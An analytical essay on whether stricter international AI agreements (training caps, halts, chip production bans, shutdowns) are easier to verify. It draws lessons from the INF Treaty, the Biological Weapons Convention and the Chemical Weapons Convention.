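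Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. American intelligence officials said that Russia had first flown it well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. Russia then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile launcher on land. They concluded that the missile could fly a forbidden distance from a mobile launcher. Russia admitted that the missile existed but put its range at 480 kilometres. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

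The total ban still defined a banned missile by a numerical limit on its range, and the parties argued about a range just below 500 kilometres. The ban did make verification easier in one respect, because American officials had to establish only what the missile could do, not how many Russia had. They detected the programme without inspectors on the ground, but detection did not persuade Russia to give it up.

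### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate, and it sets no quantity above which material counts as a weapon, because a laboratory may need the same bacteria to develop a vaccine. A government may keep such material if its type and quantity have a peaceful justification, so an inspector who found anthrax would still have to work out what it was for.

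The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Negotiators later spent six years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that the system would not catch cheaters and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

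The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. Its work on declared weapons resembled the missile eliminations. Governments reported their stocks, and inspectors checked them and watched their destruction. The last declared stockpile was destroyed by July 2023.

The chemical industry is hard to monitor because many ingredients of weapons have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, then uses thresholds to decide which sites to check. A country may hold up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for permitted purposes such as research and testing protective equipment. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine need not declare them. Factories that make more common chemicals,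 such as phosgene, which is used in plastics, must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and may be inspected if they make more than 200.

The Chemical Weapons Convention depends on honest declarations, which inspectors cannot always obtain. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its forces had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Any member can request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, but no government did so in the convention's first 25 years.

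### When a total ban is easier to check

The missile treaty gained the most from a total ban because four conditions largely held. The table compares them with the situation for AI.

| Condition | AI chips | Training runs | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing lawful closely resembles the violation | Only if the chips must be switched off or destroyed | No, because inference and small runs remain lawful | No |
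| Inspectors can find the smallest violation that matters | For large sites, but not for small clusters | For large runs at monitored sites | Rarely |
| The ban also stops the production or testing that a violator needs | Possible, because few factories make the chips | Partly, if the agreement limits chips and research | Hardly, because people can work on ordinary computers |
| The parties can count what exists and watch its removal | Largely, but perhaps a million H100s would remain unaccounted for | No, because a run is an activity and models are easy to copy | No |

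Chips are the most like missiles because they are physical objects with serial numbers, and inspectors can watch an owner destroy them. But a halt that allows existing AI systems to stay in use also keeps millions of chips in lawful operation. Finding one chip at work would therefore not prove a violation, just as finding one SS-20 would not have proved one under the rejected plan to keep 100 warheads.

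A training run is more like a nuclear test but differs in two important ways. A nuclear explosion sends out waves that other countries can detect with their own instruments, whereas a training run leaves only indirect signs such as heat and power use. A very small nuclear test also teaches a weapons designer relatively little, but a small amount of further training might make an already strong model much more capable.

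AI research has most in common with biological weapons work, because in both fields the same people and equipment can serve lawful and forbidden projects. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological programme largely from scientists who defected. This suggests that whistleblowers could help verify an AI agreement, but the first of these defectors did not reach the West until 1989, 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

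## Is a stricter agreement easier to verify?

In 1987, some American officials thought that a total ban on a class of missiles would be easier to police than a limit on their number. Several AI proposals contain parts of a similar argument. Put together, the parts run as follows:

1. A ban leaves no line to measure. If no training is lawful, inspectors need not find out how large a run was.
2. Less lawful activity leaves less to hide behind. A secret training run is easier to notice when nobody else is training.
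3. Chips that are switched off, or that nobody ever made, are easier to check than busy ones.
4. A breach big enough to matter is big enough to see.
5. A stricter agreement is therefore easier to verify.

Hardly anyone disputes the claim about idle and unmade chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, and Scher and colleagues in their draft treaty, all fall back on cutting the power and halting chip production if other methods leave doubts. Harack and colleagues lend some support to the claim about lawful activity, pointing out that computing power is finite, so the more of it inspectors can account for, the less is left for secret work. The claim about size is the most disputed. AI Frontiers expects audits of chip suppliers to expose any large hidden project, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail as the limit on training falls.

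### A ban on making AI chips

The argument works best for a ban on making new AI chips, which Barnett and colleagues call a chip production moratorium. Inspectors would only have to confirm that nobody was producing new cutting-edge chips, without having to count operations, read code or tell training from inference. Barnett and colleagues think rival states could confirm this independently "with ease".

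Barnett and colleagues argue that states could verify a moratorium by monitoring chip factories. A few dozen advanced plants make the chips, and these plants are large, expensive and easily disrupted. A rival could look for new plants in satellite images, which it could take without anyone's permission, and use images and electricity data to confirm that the existing ones had stopped. The paper also says that, as a last resort, one state might impose the moratorium alone, and that this possibility could push rivals to coordinate.

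Their readiness grades also fit the argument, at least in chip manufacturing, where the strictest rule is the easiest to check. They give a higher grade to verifying that a factory has shut down than to inspecting a working one or checking the control mechanisms in new chips.

The case that a stricter agreement is easier to verify is weaker if chip factories stay open for other work. Scher and colleagues would consider a production ban if inspectors could not track new chips or prevent smuggling. They note that inspectors would still have to confirm that each factory had closed or was making only other kinds of chip. Some of the processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone chips, and a plant that switched entirely to phone chips would still draw power. Satellite images and electricity data would then reveal little about which chips it was making, so inspectors would have to go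 inside. The alternative is to stop making advanced phone chips as well, which would cost far more.

Factory inspectors would also need a definition of an AI chip. Scher and colleagues think current designs are easy to recognise by their large, fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But they leave the exact definition to an annex, and a manufacturer could design a chip that fell just outside it. Probably only two or three plants support the TSMC process used to make most AI chips, so inspectors would have few places to visit.

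A production ban leaves existing chips and research unchecked. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues argued that the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet, and cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. A ban would prevent that growth. But the stock of chips has since reached about 20 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete about 2,500 training runs of 10^26 FLOP a year, each a hundred times the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban.

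The stock of chips would shrink as they wore out, but better algorithms could make up for the loss. If efficiency tripled every year, the gain after a little over four years would equal that from a hundredfold increase in hardware. Barnett and colleagues describe controls on existing chips and on research as helpful extensions that may not be necessary. Adding them would bring back most of the verification problems that the moratorium avoids.

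The moratorium is strict because it has no exceptions, but narrow because it covers only a few very large buildings. The agreements people usually call strict are broad, covering small clusters, further training of old models, and research.

### Exemptions bring back the line

Only a complete ban removes the need to measure training runs. The MIRI draft permits small runs, medium-sized runs that inspectors approve, and certain exempted projects, some of which are approved by default. Inspectors therefore have to judge how large a run is, what it is for, and whether its methods are on the approved list.

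A higher limit avoids some judgements about what a model is for. A hospital's model for reading scans would fall far below a cap of 10^27 FLOP, so nobody would need to check whether it was really a medical model. Under a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, the developer might need an exemption, and inspectors would have to confirm the model's purpose. A stricter limit covers more harmless projects, so governments will want more exceptions.

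Harack and colleagues found a related difficulty when they compared blunt and fine-grained controls on very large models. A blunt control, such as a restriction on how owners connect their chips, reveals almost nothing about what the chips are doing, so a state could accept it with little risk to its secrets. But it can only make a forbidden run slower and more expensive. They think a true ban on large models probably needs fine-grained controls, which expose more of the developer's work to inspectors or their automated systems. They mention powering down or destroying chips as a more extreme blunt option, but set it aside because it would so badly damage a country's AI industry.

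### How much cover lawful activity provides

If all the chips at a site must stay off, any sign that they are running is evidence of a violation, and inspectors would not need to know what kind of work they were doing. In 2025, Harack and colleagues wrote that detailed power readings from inside a data centre could not yet reliably show the kind of work being done, even if the owner was hiding nothing.

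A halt that leaves existing models in use has much less of this advantage, because banning an activity does little to help inspectors if the most similar lawful activity continues. A company that could no longer train new models would probably use the same chips to serve more customers, so its data centres might be just as busy as before. Serving customers is inference, and reinforcement learning, a banned form of training, also consists largely of inference.

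AI Frontiers argues that lawful work would do little to hide violations. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside an AI company's staff and could read, but not change, its messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Many companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so much of the evidence exists. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors with this access could enforce quite detailed rules, such as limits on post-training or on research done by AI systems, while the company continued its other work.

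This is a good reply for known companies, but a hidden state laboratory would have no inspectors. AI Frontiers relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use to find one. These methods are much better at finding large sites than small ones.

An agreement can also prohibit specific practices that could hide violations, without banning AI development. Harack and colleagues cite the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which required each side to broadcast the data from its missile tests unencrypted. The MIRI draft includes a similar request that governments not house AI chips with other computing hardware. Harack and colleagues also imagine two states that do all major AI development in large data centres at known locations and use other sites only for inference. An inspector who found training at one of those other sites would not need to determine how large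 the run was.

### Whether a serious breach would be visible

Satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the legal limit is higher than this, any single site able to break it within a year should be visible. A cap of 10^27 FLOP is well above this figure, but the ban at 10^24 is less than a hundredth of it, so much smaller sites could break the ban within a year.

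The result is less favorable to a cap if hidden sites are possible. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 100,000 H100s, although they think one would be difficult to conceal. Such a site could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough to exceed even the highest caps that anyone has proposed in detail.

Supporters of a low limit can reply that a breach may be too small to be dangerous. MIRI set its limit below the level at which it expects danger, so inspectors could miss a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP without disaster. This defence is fair for models trained from scratch, but much less convincing for further training of an already strong model, which could be dangerous at a scale too small for satellites to detect.

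A stricter agreement also makes a small hidden site more valuable. Under a high cap, 10,000 secret H100s would be about 0.05% of the world's AI computing power, but under a worldwide shutdown they might be the largest working AI cluster. Their owner could benefit without training a model. At a tenth of their peak speed, just 100 H100s could generate about 70,000 tokens a second from an existing 70-billion-parameter model, while every other country had given up such systems.

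On the other hand, a shutdown would make some evidence clearer. Nobody would have a lawful reason to buy spare parts for AI servers or hire people to run them, and one working AI chip would prove a violation. It is hard to say whether clearer evidence would outweigh the greater temptation to cheat.

A low limit on training needs a ban on research if it is to last, and the claim that a serious breach would be visible is least true of that ban. Harack and colleagues explain that such a rule is hard to verify because a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but can hardly prove that no team anywhere in the country is doing a certain kind of work. With every additional prohibition, a government has to prove that one more activity isn't happening.

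### Comparing the agreements

The table gives a rough judgement of how hard each problem would be if the United States and China admitted inspectors to their declared sites. The hardest problem in each row is in bold.

| Agreement | Measuring runs or abilities | Checking declared sites | Finding hidden chips | Checking research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | **Hard: tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability** | Moderate: inspectors must know which models are running | Moderate to hard: depends on the compute needed | Not restricted |
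| Cap at 10^27 FLOP | **Moderate: few runs, but disputes over what to count** | Moderate: large sites could break the cap within weeks | Moderate: a year-long breach takes about 80,000 H100s | Not restricted |
| Halt at 10^24 FLOP, with existing models in use | Moderate: many runs, but inspectors approve the larger ones first | Hard: training can resemble lawful inference | Hard: a year-long breach takes about 80 H100s | **Very hard: a small group can work without much hardware** |
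| Ban on new AI chips only | None | **Easy to moderate: factories may still make other chips** | Existing chips not covered; secret factories hard to build | Not restricted |
| Shutdown of AI chips | None without exemptions | Easy: inspectors confirm that the power is off | **Hard: a few chips can run an old model** | Not restricted, unless added |

Under a high cap on training compute, a violator needs so many chips that inspectors can concentrate on big companies and large sites. The main uncertainty is the total compute used for each model, including for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. Measurement is even harder under a capability limit.

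Under the halt, research is harder to check than hidden chips because chips are finite in number and leave sales records, while ideas aren't and don't. An undetected discovery would also reduce the number of chips a violator needed, which would make hidden chips harder to find.

At declared sites, a shutdown is easier to verify than the halt, because inspectors have little to do beyond confirming that the chips stay off. It is not necessarily easier to verify elsewhere, because inspectors would still have to search for small clusters, and governments would have more reason to hide them.

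These comparisons suggest that verification does not get steadily harder or easier as an agreement gets stricter. Moving from a cap of 10^27 to a ban at 10^24 cuts the number of chips needed for a violation by a factor of a thousand and usually adds a research ban. The world's data centres keep running under that halt, so inspectors must still tell training from inference, a problem that only a shutdown removes. The halt therefore has three hard problems at once, while the shutdown has one and the high cap has none as hard.

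The pattern assumes that a shutdown has few exemptions and that a high cap stays high. If hospitals, armed forces and safety researchers could keep their chips running, inspectors would again have to check what those chips were doing. If regulators kept lowering the cap to match better algorithms, they would eventually have to search for clusters as small as those they would look for under the halt, while new training methods still arrived every year.

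Nobody has put any of these agreements into practice, so the ranking is a judgement based on separate pieces of evidence. It is firmest between the halt and the high cap, because they differ so much in scale. The halt and a shutdown are closer, and their order depends on how governments would respond to the greater reward for hiding a few chips.

### Checking the rule and preventing the danger

Some loose rules are also very easy to check. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on LessWrong, proposes that AI companies follow a calendar that slows their move from one generation of frontier models to the next. The public could easily see whether they kept to it. According to the post, Chinese companies might also be more willing to accept a rule that left them a chance to catch up.

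However, public dates would show little about what companies were doing internally. A company could follow the calendar while using unreleased models to speed up its own research. The ban on new chips has a similar weakness, since everyone could comply while developers trained more dangerous models on the chips they already had.

A rule that is harder to verify may still prevent more harm. Suppose, for illustration, that lawful development under a high cap has a 20% chance of leading to disaster, while nothing lawful under a halt is dangerous. Suppose also that under either agreement there is a 10% chance that someone tries to cheat, and that every attempt inspectors miss ends in disaster. If inspectors catch 95% of attempts under the cap but only 60% under the halt, the total risk of disaster is about 20.4% under the cap and 4% under the halt.

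The result depends mostly on what the cap permits. If the development it permits carried a risk of only 1%, the total risk under the cap would be about 1.5%, and the cap would be safer than the halt. The greater reward for cheating under a halt also matters, because the halt in the original example would lose its advantage if the chance of an attempt to cheat rose from 10% to about 51%.

People who disagree about the danger of AI may therefore disagree about the halt even if they share the same estimates of what inspectors can find. MIRI expects superintelligence to be disastrous, so it has good reason to accept weaker verification in return for a lower limit. Someone who believes that models trained with less than 10^27 FLOP will remain manageable has little reason to do so.

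### Consent to inspection

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and political objections may stop verification before technical limits do. A state might refuse even a method that works, because of what inspectors would learn or what the state would lose under the agreement.

A stricter agreement can be verified while exposing fewer secrets. A government that switches its chips off doesn't have to show anyone its code, and a rival can watch closed factories from space. To verify a detailed limit on post-training, inspectors might need to read most of what an AI company writes. Fear of exposure can lead a government to obstruct inspections. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared that what they learned about his security services would help foreign powers attack his regime.

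AI Frontiers argues that little secrecy would be lost, because AI companies already leak. Employees change jobs and publish research, and foreign intelligence services can bribe staff or break into networks. Harack and colleagues accept the principle that inspectors cannot give away what a rival's spies already know. But stealing secrets takes time and may fail, whereas resident inspectors would have access every day. The argument also applies better to companies than to armed forces, which protect their information more carefully.

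A shutdown reveals the least, but it takes away the benefits of AI that people already use, while a high cap takes away almost nothing at first. Technically simple agreements may therefore be the hardest to negotiate. Harack and colleagues left large-scale power-downs out of their analysis, which suggests that they consider that option remote.

Governments may also demand more certainty as they give up more. Harack and colleagues imagine a verification system that works perfectly but covers only 80% of a state's computing hardware, and say that whether the other 20% is acceptable depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the state had a million H100s, the uncovered 200,000 could reach 10^27 FLOP in about five months and 10^24 in three and a half hours. Inspectors would therefore have some time to act under a high cap but almost none under a halt.

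Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that perfect verification is impossible and that negotiators should instead aim to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each side prefers to comply. Wagman, who once headed Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, doubts that the two countries could agree on a permanent speed limit for AI. She thinks they could agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves, or unusual growth in the use of computing power.

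An agreement to pause AI development once certain warning signs appear would combine loose and strict rules. Before the pause was triggered, inspectors would have to measure the warning signs inside companies that were still developing AI, and a dispute over a measurement could delay the pause. Afterwards, they would have to verify the pause itself, taking into account whatever chips, models and methods had accumulated by then.
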